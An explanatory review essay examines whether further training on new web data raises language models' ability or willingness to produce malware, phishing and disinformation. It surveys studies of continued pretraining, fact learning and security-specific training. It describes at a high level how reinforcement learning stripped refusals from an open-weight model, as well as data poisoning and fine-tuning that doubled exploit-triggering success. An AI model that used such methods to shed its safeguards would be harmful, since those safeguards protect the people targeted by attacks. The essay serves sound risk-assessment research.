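# Whether fine-tuning on new web data raises language models' capacity for harmful content

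## What an update is, and what "capacity for harmful content" means

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing and produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Because its knowledge is limited to its training data, developers keep it current by training it further on new web pages, conversations with users and documents from business customers. An update is any further training of an existing model on new data, whatever the method.

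Some of that new material describes how to break into computers, defraud people or spread propaganda. Security researchers and policymakers therefore ask whether updates make a model better at producing malware (software that damages or spies on computers), phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and disinformation. An update can increase the number of harmful answers by teaching the model something new or by making it less likely to refuse requests it could already fulfill. A developer who confuses the two will choose the wrong remedy. For example, removing dangerous documents from the training data does little if the model has only stopped refusing.

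### How developers build a model

Development begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make its predictions more accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which describes the training data for Claude Opus 5, puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge, but the resulting "base model" only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

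In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains a pretrained model on example prompts paired with the desired answers, which makes it more like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training rewards those that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Rewarding attempts that pass a check can teach the model a skill that no training document describes, because it learns from what worked.

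Refusal training uses these same methods to teach a model to decline harmful requests, but it leaves much of the underlying ability in place. OpenAI researchers showed this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They took gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and gave it further reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks, such as a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers call a model trained this way a helpful-only model and use it to measure ability separately from refusal.

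### How developers update a model

The most familiar source of new data is a fresh web crawl, in which software visits public pages and copies their text. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic lists pages that its crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026, along with Common Crawl, a public repository of web pages. A developer can add such text to an existing model through continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction on raw text, or use it to train a successor from scratch. Strictly speaking, only continued pretraining is an update. The distinction affects the evidence because a successor usually differs from its predecessor in size, method and much else besides its data. The Opus 5 summary gives "not applicable" under model dependencies, so it shows how recent the data are but not that they were added to an older model.

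Customers make updates too. A company might fine-tune a model on its own support emails so that it answers in the company's style. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service for models whose weights they keep private. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. The dataset can be tiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of stronger models.

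Developers also train models on user data. For Opus 5, Anthropic lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Any source that outsiders can contribute to, including websites and user ratings, makes data poisoning possible, which means planting training data to change how a model behaves.

Retrieval keeps a model current without changing its weights. Software looks up text at the time of use and places it in the prompt. A model with a search tool can therefore read last week's account of a software flaw without having trained on it. The effect can be large: Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training in web browsing because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. A fair test of an update gives the old and new models the same search tool, so that gains from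 search are not attributed to training.

### Ability, willingness and marginal gain

Ability is how good a model's harmful output is when the model tries to produce it. Willingness is how often the model complies with a harmful request instead of refusing. A model that refuses to answer can score low on a test whatever its ability. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one of Wallace and colleagues' tests, a set of long-form questions about biological threats, because it refused to answer. After training that removed the refusals and also drilled the model in biology, it scored above the human experts.

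Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of high ability without willingness. The two are configurations of one model with different safeguards. Testers told a helpful-only version to run two fake grassroots campaigns on simulated social media, one to depress turnout for a candidate and one to inflame social divisions. That version had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, but the fully trained version refused both tasks.

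Many studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, rather than either quantity directly. This rate mostly measures willingness, because an answer can count as a success even when the malware in it would not run. Tests of hacking ability more often use capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string. An attempt counts as a success only if the solver finds the string.

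Marginal gain is the ability that an update adds beyond the earlier model and an ordinary web search. The idea comes from the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. For an update, the natural baseline is the same model a month or a year earlier. If that version could already write a serviceable phishing email, the new version's ability to write an equally good one is not a marginal gain.

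Real-world harm is distinct from a model's capacity for harmful content. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate harm from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using judgements from experts and from language models that stood in for experts, and estimated that current AI raised the total risk in seven. No single factor accounted for the increase. They advise against relying on the exact figures, but the method is useful because it separates an attack's chance of success from how often it is tried. A better phishing email changes the probability of success but does no damage if nobody sends it. The influence campaigns in the Anthropic test targeted simulated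 users, and the company does not treat the scores as proof of an effect on real people.

### Putting ability and willingness together

The rate at which a model gives usable harmful output to those who ask is a product of two probabilities:

usable harmful output = probability of complying × probability of success when complying

The following numbers are invented.

| | Before the update | After the update |
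|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 2% | 40% |
| Output works, when the model complies | 40% | 35% |
| Usable harmful output | 0.8% | 14% |

Usable output rises 17.5-fold because compliance rises by a factor of 20 while success falls to 0.875 of its old level (20 × 0.875 = 17.5). Calling the updated model "17 times more dangerous" would roughly describe what a casual user could extract from it, but would wrongly imply that the model had learned to do the task better, when it had become worse.

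Had compliance stayed at 2%, even a perfect success rate would have raised usable output only to 2%, or 2.5 times the starting figure. When a model refuses nearly everything, greater willingness can therefore raise usable output much more than greater ability can. Once a model complies with nearly everything, only greater ability can raise it much further.

The formula is harder to apply to real tests because a model's success rate depends partly on which requests it answers, and because users can ask again. A model that answers 2% of requests may be answering only the mildest and easiest. If it answers 40%, it takes on harder ones too, so its success rate can drop with no loss of ability. A helpful-only model avoids this problem because it attempts the same full set of requests before and after the update. As for repeated requests, if each attempt has a 0.8% chance of producing a usable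 output, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one about 55% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but rare compliance still protects less well against a persistent user than against one who asks once.

The pattern in the invented example has partly appeared in an experiment. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four small models on posts from Twitter/X. One group of models received short, very popular posts, which the researchers classed as junk, and a control group received a similar quantity of long posts that nobody had shared or liked. All the models then went through the same brief supervised fine-tuning. After the junk posts, Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on school science questions with step-by-step reasoning fell from 77.2% to 57.2%, while its score for following harmful instructions rose from 61.4 to 88.8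 out of 100. The control posts moved the same figures much less, to 72.1% and 68.0, so the extra training alone does not explain the change. However, school science is only a stand-in for harmful skill, and these tests do not establish whether the additional harmful answers would have been useful to a criminal.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that updates make models more dangerous can now take the form of an argument.

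1. New training data contain material that could teach harmful skills.
2. Training on that material raises the model's ability.
3. The gain exceeds what the earlier model or a web search already offered.
4. The updated model complies when someone asks.

Therefore updates raise a model's capacity for harmful content.

"Capacity" in the conclusion is ambiguous. If it means ability, the fourth premise is unnecessary, since a model that refuses to use a skill still has it. If it means usable output, greater willingness can increase it without the second and third premises, as the invented example shows. People who appear to disagree about updates sometimes mean different things by "capacity".

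Hardly anyone disputes the first premise for an unfiltered crawl. People disagree about what remains after a data filter, which removes chosen documents or examples before training. Removing manuals for crime may not be enough, because the same knowledge is often useful for both attack and defence. Wallace and colleagues point out that harmful ability could arise as a by-product of training in general science or ordinary security work.

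Their experiments give evidence both for and against the second premise. Reinforcement learning on tasks chosen for the purpose raised gpt-oss's scores in biology, which the researchers attribute partly to new ability and partly to the loss of refusals. But gpt-oss was pretrained on only about half as much biology-related text as o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and performed about as well on biology once both had received the same training against refusals. Wallace and colleagues infer that an adversary might gain little, at least quickly, from further pretraining on biology text. This is evidence against the version of the premise that matters most for a routine web refresh. However, the comparison covers only two different models in a single field, and half as much biology text is still a great deal for a model to learn from.

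The best-known sceptics of the third premise are Kapoor and colleagues. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, scams and disinformation, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed what open models added to existing tools. They did not show that the models added nothing, and their survey dates from early 2024, when they expected the risk to change as models improved. In June 2026, announcing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described its strongest models as a "substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", meaning help with serious harm that those actors could not get from other sources such as search engines. This answers the sceptics about whole models, but the argument about updates also needs evidence of how much of the uplift comes from newer data.

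Developers dispute the fourth premise by pointing to refusal training, and their critics reply that updates can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. Compliance is usually partial. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 61 malicious programming requests, ten times each and without the extra safeguards used in its products, the model refused 90.3% of the time. The premise is easily satisfied for open-weight models, since a skilled user can train the refusals out. The case against updating such models therefore depends on ability and marginal gain, whereas for a closed model a change in willingness may matter more than anything the model has learned.

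### The GPT-2 studies

In 2019 Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie, at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, assembled four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on each and checked whether the output matched the ideology of the source texts. OpenAI's report on the model, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), quotes their conclusion that the fine-tuned versions "can produce substantively consistent text". Fine-tuning also made the output much harder for GROVER, an automatic detector of machine-written text, to recognise. GPT-2 had no refusal training for fine-tuning to undo, so these were changes in what the model could write.

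Fine-tuning GPT-2 took 10 to 12 hours on a rented machine of modest power and produced a narrow skill. The results always sounded like manifestos, and nobody could easily turn a white supremacist version into an Islamist one. A year later the same centre tested GPT-3, a much larger model. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, found that a few sample texts in the prompt could replace that training. Asked about the QAnon conspiracy theory with no examples, GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly factual answers; after three slanted questions and answers, it replied as a believer would. The researchers judged the output by reading it and did not score the two models against each other. The episode still bears directly on the third premise, because fine-tuning on extremist text clearly improved on plain GPT-2, but within about a year a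 newer model offered much the same capability to anyone with access and a few paragraphs to paste in.

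## What a model learns from new web text

Suppose a software maker discovers a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to break in, and publishes an advisory about it. The software maker names the product, the affected versions and the type of flaw, and tells users to install a fix, but usually leaves out a working attack. A language model's existing training data predate the advisory. The next web crawl collects it, and the model's developer trains the model on it.

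The updated model may have the fact stored in its weights and still fail to recall it when someone asks. Carrying out a procedure, in this case writing and debugging a program that uses the flaw, is harder still. An attacker needs the procedure, but the large studies of updates have measured only how well models predict new text and answer questions about it.

### How text gets into the weights

As the model predicts each token of the advisory during continued pretraining, the training algorithm computes a loss:

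loss = −log(probability given to the actual next token)

If the model gives the correct version number a probability of 1%, the loss for that token is about 4.6. At 50%, it is about 0.7. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. This calculation gives the version number no more importance than any other token, and it does not measure whether the model can use the number.

A model rarely learns a fact from a single exposure. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in models with 360 million weights, accuracy on invented facts rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that for a model with a billion weights to learn the facts in a single text, those facts must take up roughly 0.003% of the training data. If that share held for an update of 6 billion tokens, it would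 come to 180,000 tokens, or 300 copies of a 600-token advisory. Larger models probably need fewer copies.

How well a model learns from new text depends on how the text is worded as well as how often it is repeated. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 32 billion weights on 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the models' training data ended. With small training batches, a 7-billion-weight model improved for about 20 exposures to the same text, then got sharply worse as it overfitted to the exact wording at the expense of more general learning. With nine paraphrases of each document, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. Larger batches, which mix in more unrelated text, also prevented much of the decline.

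Retelling the material as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers worked better still. In the run that most closely imitated original pretraining, the model initially scored 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about stated facts. Repeating the original documents raised this to 37.2%, and the retellings alone raised it to 42.3%. On questions that required combining facts, the score rose from 41.3% to 42.1% with the original documents and to 50.9% with the retellings.

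Journalists, bloggers and people asking for help on forums write their own accounts of a famous vulnerability, but an obscure one may have only its advisory. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models hardly learned new facts about rarely mentioned people, places and organisations. It also found that the loss is a poor guide to learning. Over 100 passes through the same documents, a small Llama model kept getting better at predicting the text, but its factual recall peaked at the third to fifth pass and then collapsed. If software flaws follow the same pattern, models learn most about the flaws that are easiest to find with a web search, which weakens the case that training on a crawl adds harmful capability beyond what a search already provides.

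### Eleven years of web crawls

New training can also overwrite what a model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is replay, which mixes old data in with the new. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested replay in *TiC-LM*, using 114 successive snapshots of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on the earliest snapshot, then updated it on each later one in turn. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, each on all the data available up to a cutoff date, with the cutoffs about two years apart.

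Without replay, the updated models became worse at predicting older pages. Their log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was on average 0.082 higher than that of a model trained from scratch on the whole period, which means roughly 8.5% more uncertainty about each token. The best method spent half of each month's training on the new snapshot and half on replaying earlier ones, and reduced the size of the weight adjustments over time. This removed the gap and nearly matched the series of models retrained from scratch, with 2.6 times fewer training tokens (440 billion instead of 1.16 trillion).

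Replay can increase a model's error where the facts change quickly. On documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, updating without replay gave about the same error on current versions as full retraining. Using old data for half the training raised log-perplexity by about 0.03, and giving every past month an equal share raised it by about 0.12. Many of the replayed pages predated PyTorch. By contrast, replay helped on NumPy, a library dating from 1995. An advisory is probably closer to the PyTorch case, since older pages may still recommend the version it warns against.

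Li and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text because the models scored so low on factual questions that the trends were mostly noise. Their results therefore show that a model adapts to new text, but not that it could identify which versions of a product are vulnerable. Training on eleven years of new web pages barely changed these small models' general ability. The average score on 22 standard tasks was 48.5 after the first snapshot and 50.1 after one of the best sequences of updates, compared with 50.6 for full retraining.

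### Training on text from after the cutoff

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing recall in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They continued pretraining six open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff, the date its original training data ends. They then asked the models true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news.

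Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances performance across the possible answers. Many individual answers changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The table shows the results for four of the models on true-or-false questions about these events, as shares of all questions.

| Model (size in billions of weights) | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Net change |
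|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 (7) | 25.3% | 13.1% | +12.2 |
| OLMo2 (1) | 21.5% | 16.7% | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 18.1% | 13.2% | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 10.7% | 11.8% | −1.1 |

Across 191 combinations of model and training settings, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each new one they gained. Even so, five of the six models also improved on events before the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to overlap between crawls. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in the new snapshots were new. The rest had been crawled before, and some of their pages had changed while others had not, so training on an ordinary crawl also replays some older text. After three successive updates, each on six months of data, one model's score on old events was almost unchanged (0.536 before, 0.535 after), and it did about as well on new events as it did after a single large update.

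One check complicates the claim that the models learned new facts. It used additional questions written from pages published after the last training snapshot, about events none of the models could have read about. Five of the six models improved on these questions too, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. At least part of the improvement must therefore come from something broader than recalling particular reports, perhaps a better sense of current affairs or of how to answer this kind of question. The news scores are therefore weak evidence that a model learned the version number in any single advisory.

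Average scores on 13 general tasks changed by at most 0.01, although one model lost 0.06 on a test of common sense. As in *TiC-LM*, the tests covered knowledge and general ability but not refusals or harmful skill, so stable scores do not rule out a change in either.

### Knowing a fact and being able to use it

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on 1,000 invented facts, all written as statements such as "The capital of X is Y". One copy had already trained on other facts phrased in five ways, including questions and commands, while the other had trained only on statements. Both completed the statements almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list entry ending in a colon, the first copy gave the right capital 97.7% of the time and the second never did.

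The second copy had still learned the capitals. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the familiar sentence produces, accuracy on the list entries rose from zero to 96.3%. A model might likewise complete a sentence from the advisory but fail to fill in a form field labeled "Affected versions:". Commercial models have been trained on questions in many forms, so they should have this problem less often. But one wrong answer to a tester's question doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

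Using a new fact is harder for a language model than repeating it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained models of 4 and 8 billion weights on invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a certain metal melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Using this fact meant working out that a vessel made of the metal could not hold liquid nitrogen. After training on the same sentence in two fixed formats, the models often stated the relevant fact without answering the question. Accuracy was 26–28 percentage points higher when the graders accepted such answers than when they required the right conclusion. With 24 varied examples per fact, the difference shrank to 3–4 points.

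Later training reduced the model's recall of earlier facts. After training on twenty facts, the 4-billion-weight model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned each from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned each from varied examples. Even when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the original increase in the fact's likelihood.

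Even the question about the metal vessel takes only one step of reasoning, but to exploit a software flaw, a model has to find the faulty code, write an input that triggers it, run the attempt and correct its mistakes. The advisory supplies a few of the facts, and the rest must come from programming skill the model already has or from training aimed at security work.

### Does fine-tuning teach anything new?

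Many researchers have argued that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made the best-known version of this argument in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They worked with very small models whose abilities they could inspect. In one task, they took a model that could already count how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter. In the training strings, the two counts always differed by the same number, so the model could succeed by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

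They found that fine-tuning usually learned a small addition of this kind, which they named a "wrapper", and left the old ability underneath. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could bring the old ability back. Experiments on a model trained on simple children's stories gave similar results. If large models behave similarly, a customer's fine-tuning could bring back a harmful skill that refusal training had only hidden.

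In the vulnerability case, the wrapper view explains the model's skill better than its knowledge of new facts. A model may already be able to exploit a familiar type of flaw, in which case fine-tuning only brings out that skill. But fine-tuning cannot bring out the version number in an advisory published after pretraining. Critics also object to the idea that fine-tuning adds only a thin layer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skills. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) cites work showing that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of fine-tuning, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. The paper attributes part of the dispute to loose definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities".

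In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested how a model learns new facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, in proportion to the number of new facts learned. When they trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on separate facts that it had known well was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

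More recent work has found that much of this damage can be avoided. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer open-weight models. Ordinary fine-tuning taught a small Qwen model about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on old facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the answers of an earlier copy of the same model, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

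They traced the damage mainly to interference between similar items. Invented place names that resembled real ones disrupted the model's knowledge of real places, while random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. A new flaw in a well-known product resembles earlier flaws in the same product, so a model fine-tuned carelessly on advisories might mix up their version numbers. A developer can therefore reduce slow uptake and invented answers, and these problems are no longer a strong reason to think that supervised fine-tuning cannot add knowledge.

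### Training on the advisory or searching for it

Search puts the advisory in the prompt, so it avoids the repetition and the forgetting. In the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly with the relevant fact in its prompt and 4% without it. These figures used lenient grading, so they are not directly comparable with the 46% that survived twenty rounds of training, which used strict grading. The experiments also used invented facts, not software flaws. Still, for a user who can name the product and ask about it, training on the advisory probably adds little to search.

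Training can add more than search when nobody knows what to search for. A model reviewing thousands of lines of code might recognise a pattern from a security advisory in its training data, even if no query mentions it. An agent could instead look up every component by name, but that takes time and works only if it can identify the components. Training also helps a model without internet access, although whoever runs it could paste the advisory into the prompt.

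The benefit of search also depends on how the model uses the pages it retrieves. Dai and colleagues, cited by Öncel and colleagues, found that accuracy on news from after the training cutoff still declined when models could retrieve articles. Tang (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied a method that converts retrieved documents into small sets of extra weights. It made models more faithful to documents that conflicted with their earlier knowledge and less easily misled by irrelevant search results. The method might also help a model use a new report that a product is unsafe when years of its training text called the product safe.

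Training also has an advantage over search in supplying background knowledge. An advisory that mentions a memory error is useful only to a reader who understands how programs manage memory. Lee and colleagues found that their models lacked some of the background knowledge needed for their 36 documents. Continued pretraining on textbooks covering that knowledge raised a 1-billion-weight model's score on it from 43.8% to 54.5%, and a 7-billion-weight model's from 68.6% to 72.7%. It also helped the models draw inferences from the documents. A search tool could fetch the same textbooks, but the model would have to identify the missing knowledge and work through the material each time. An update is therefore more likely to produce a marginal gain by teaching background knowledge or a practised skill than by adding one more advisory.

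## Malware and hacking skill

Computer security is a good field for comparing background knowledge with practised skill, because researchers have trained models on both. Some trained a model on billions of tokens of security text and then quizzed it, while others had the model practise on exercises that a program could mark. Training on text produced modest gains in knowledge, but the two main projects did not test whether the model wrote better malware. Practice gave mixed results. OpenAI's well-funded attempt barely changed the scores, while a later project led by Beihang University in Beijing nearly doubled one score.

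### Reading about security

In *PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) at the security company Trend Micro collected 191 million tokens of news, books, company websites, encyclopedia articles and threat reports. Some of the reports came from analysts who monitor underground forums. The team then trained a small classifier to find similar pages in FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. It selected 15.3 billion tokens, and 2.57 billion remained after the team removed duplicates. They then continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on both collections.

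They report a 15.88% improvement in a combined score, which they calculated from seven tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for a professional security certificate (CISSP) | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| Questions about threat intelligence | 64.2% | 66.8% |
| Matching a flaw to the type of mistake behind it | 59.1% | 67.8% |
| Identifying attack techniques in a description (score out of 100) | 27.2 | 31.4 |
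| General security quiz (CyberMetric) | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| General security quiz (SecEval) | 49.7% | 50.1% |
| Rating a flaw's severity (average error, lower is better) | 1.27 | 1.09 |

The combined score adds the first six results, as fractions, and subtracts the error in the seventh. It rose from 2.29 to 2.66, and about half of that rise came from the severity test. Subtracting the error also shrinks the starting total, which inflates the percentage gain. The other six tests together improved by only 5.2%. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) repeats the gain as 15.88 percentage points, but no accuracy score rose by as much as 9 points.

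Training on the filtered web pages alone raised the combined score by 11.53%, compared with 2.10% for the curated text, although the web text had more than 13 times as many tokens. This supports the second premise in a limited sense, because it shows that a model can learn about security from crawled pages on the subject. A routine web refresh would mix those pages with far more text on other subjects, so its effect would probably be smaller.

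A team at Cisco got a similar result with nearly twice as much text. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe crawling more than 4 terabytes of raw data, keeping 5.1 billion tokens, and training a model called Foundation-Sec-8B on them. The model's accuracy at matching software flaws to the mistakes that caused them rose from 63.0% to 72.0%, slightly above the 70.9% of a Llama model almost nine times its size. Its accuracy on threat-intelligence questions rose from 62.3% to 66.2%. It did not improve on two broader security quizzes, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 61.7% to 59.3%.

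The Cisco researchers ran their own crawl partly because FineWeb's English-language filter would discard many descriptions of vulnerabilities, which are full of code and abbreviations. A developer who updates a model on a similarly filtered crawl may therefore train it on fewer of these descriptions than the web contains.

In both projects, accuracy rose most on a task in which the model reads a public description of a vulnerability and identifies the underlying weakness from more than 900 types. This skill is useful to an analyst who sorts vulnerability reports. Malware has to run on the victim's computer and do its damage before security software stops it, and none of these tests involves writing a program. Kassianik and colleagues note that their model is "not designed or optimized for coding tasks".

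Better knowledge could still help an attacker indirectly. A model that recognises a type of mistake has an advantage in finding it in unfamiliar code, which a quiz would not measure. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that scores on multiple-choice tests are also sensitive to prompt format, and that the questions bear little resemblance to real security work. The quizzes are therefore good evidence that a model has learned about security, but weak evidence for or against its ability to write malware.

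One of Trend Micro's later experiments suggests that the form of the training data can matter more than the quantity. Yu and colleagues collected about 2,400 correct worked solutions to security problems from o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model. The original Llama scored 72.9% on the certificate questions when it could reason before answering. A version trained on the security text, followed by a little general fine-tuning, scored 76.0%. A version trained only on the worked solutions scored 75.8%, and one trained on both scored 77.8%. The solutions came to less than 2 million tokens but helped about as much as the security text, which was more than a thousand times longer. Some of the solutions' benefit may have come from teaching the model to reason at greater length, which would help in any exam.

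### OpenAI's attempt to train a hacker

OpenAI ran the most thorough published test of what an attacker could gain by training an open-weight model to hack. In the August 2025 study, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

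The researchers gave the model 264 capture-the-flag tasks for practice, taken from high school, college and other competitions. The tasks included breaking codes, analyzing compiled programs and attacking websites. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could search the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained the solutions. They kept the professional-level tasks for the final test.

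The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional tasks, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. Both versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model from earlier that year. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a series of steps to reach its target. Every model scored zero unless it received hints.

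The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, had it choose the best of several possible next steps, and repeated the same tasks many times. Neither of the first two methods raised its success rate by more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

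The biology results help explain why the hacking scores changed so little. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. Neither could help much in the hacking tests. Training on security data can weaken refusals, but gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and it found something helpful in only 4%.

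More specialised training improved biology performance less than the overall scores suggest. The researchers had o3 insert errors into published laboratory procedures and trained the model, gpt-oss, to find them, but gpt-oss still did worse than human experts. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fully trained version scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others.

When the model failed at hacking, it was usually for reasons unrelated to security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints or gave up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, using tools over many steps, so a few hundred more exercises could add little.

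This is evidence against the second premise for one model and one kind of training, but there may have been a small improvement, since some of the confidence intervals were several points wide. The researchers acknowledge that their training set was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also expected that more elaborate software around the model could improve its performance.

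### Practising on real software flaws

A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (*CyberFactory*, 2026) trained a model on flaws in real software and got a much larger gain. They started from public vulnerability records, like the advisory in the previous section. For each record, they found the software versions from just before and just after the fix. An automatic check could then test whether an input triggered the flaw in the old version but not in the fixed one.

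The researchers used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, as the teacher. They gave it written instructions for analysing software and kept only the solutions that passed the check. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen 3.5, another open-weight model, on these solutions and on examples of repairing flaws and answering questions.

They tested the trained model on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. For each vulnerability, the model receives a description and the project's code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. With one hour per task, the original Qwen 3.5 succeeded on 29.6% of tasks and the trained version on 58.1%. The trained version also outscored its teacher, which scored 43.3% without the written instructions and 46.5% with them, although the 46.5% came from 15-minute attempts.

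The new model was more successful than the original and also worked differently. It checked its findings about once per task, using a step from the teacher's instructions that the original model had never used. It submitted five or more guesses on 2.0% of tasks, down from 10.4% for the original. The new model did not receive the instructions during the test, so it had learned from fine-tuning a way of working that would be hard to get from a web search.

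Even so, the 28.5-point gain overstates how much the training helps attackers. Triggering a flaw often just crashes the program, and turning a crash into a break-in takes further work that CyberGym does not test. Some of the training bugs came from OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-finding project that also supplied CyberGym's bugs. Yang and colleagues do not describe removing the test bugs from the training data, so part of the gain may come from the model having seen them in training.

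The third premise also requires a comparison with what was already available. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model with no special training from this team, scored 51.7% under the same conditions. Therefore, 22.1 of the 28.5 points gained through training only matched a model that anyone could already download, and the remaining 6.4 points went beyond it. The full 28.5 points are the right figure for a developer deciding whether to update Qwen 3.5, but 6.4 is closer to the right figure for judging whether attackers gained a new ability.

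### Learning from its own successes

A model can also improve at hacking exercises without a teacher or any new text. Wei and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter coding model attempt 54 capture-the-flag tasks from a high school competition. They fine-tuned it on its 33 successful attempts, then tested it on 36 other tasks from the same competition. After five passes through the data, it consistently did better than the original. After ten passes, its solutions were less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

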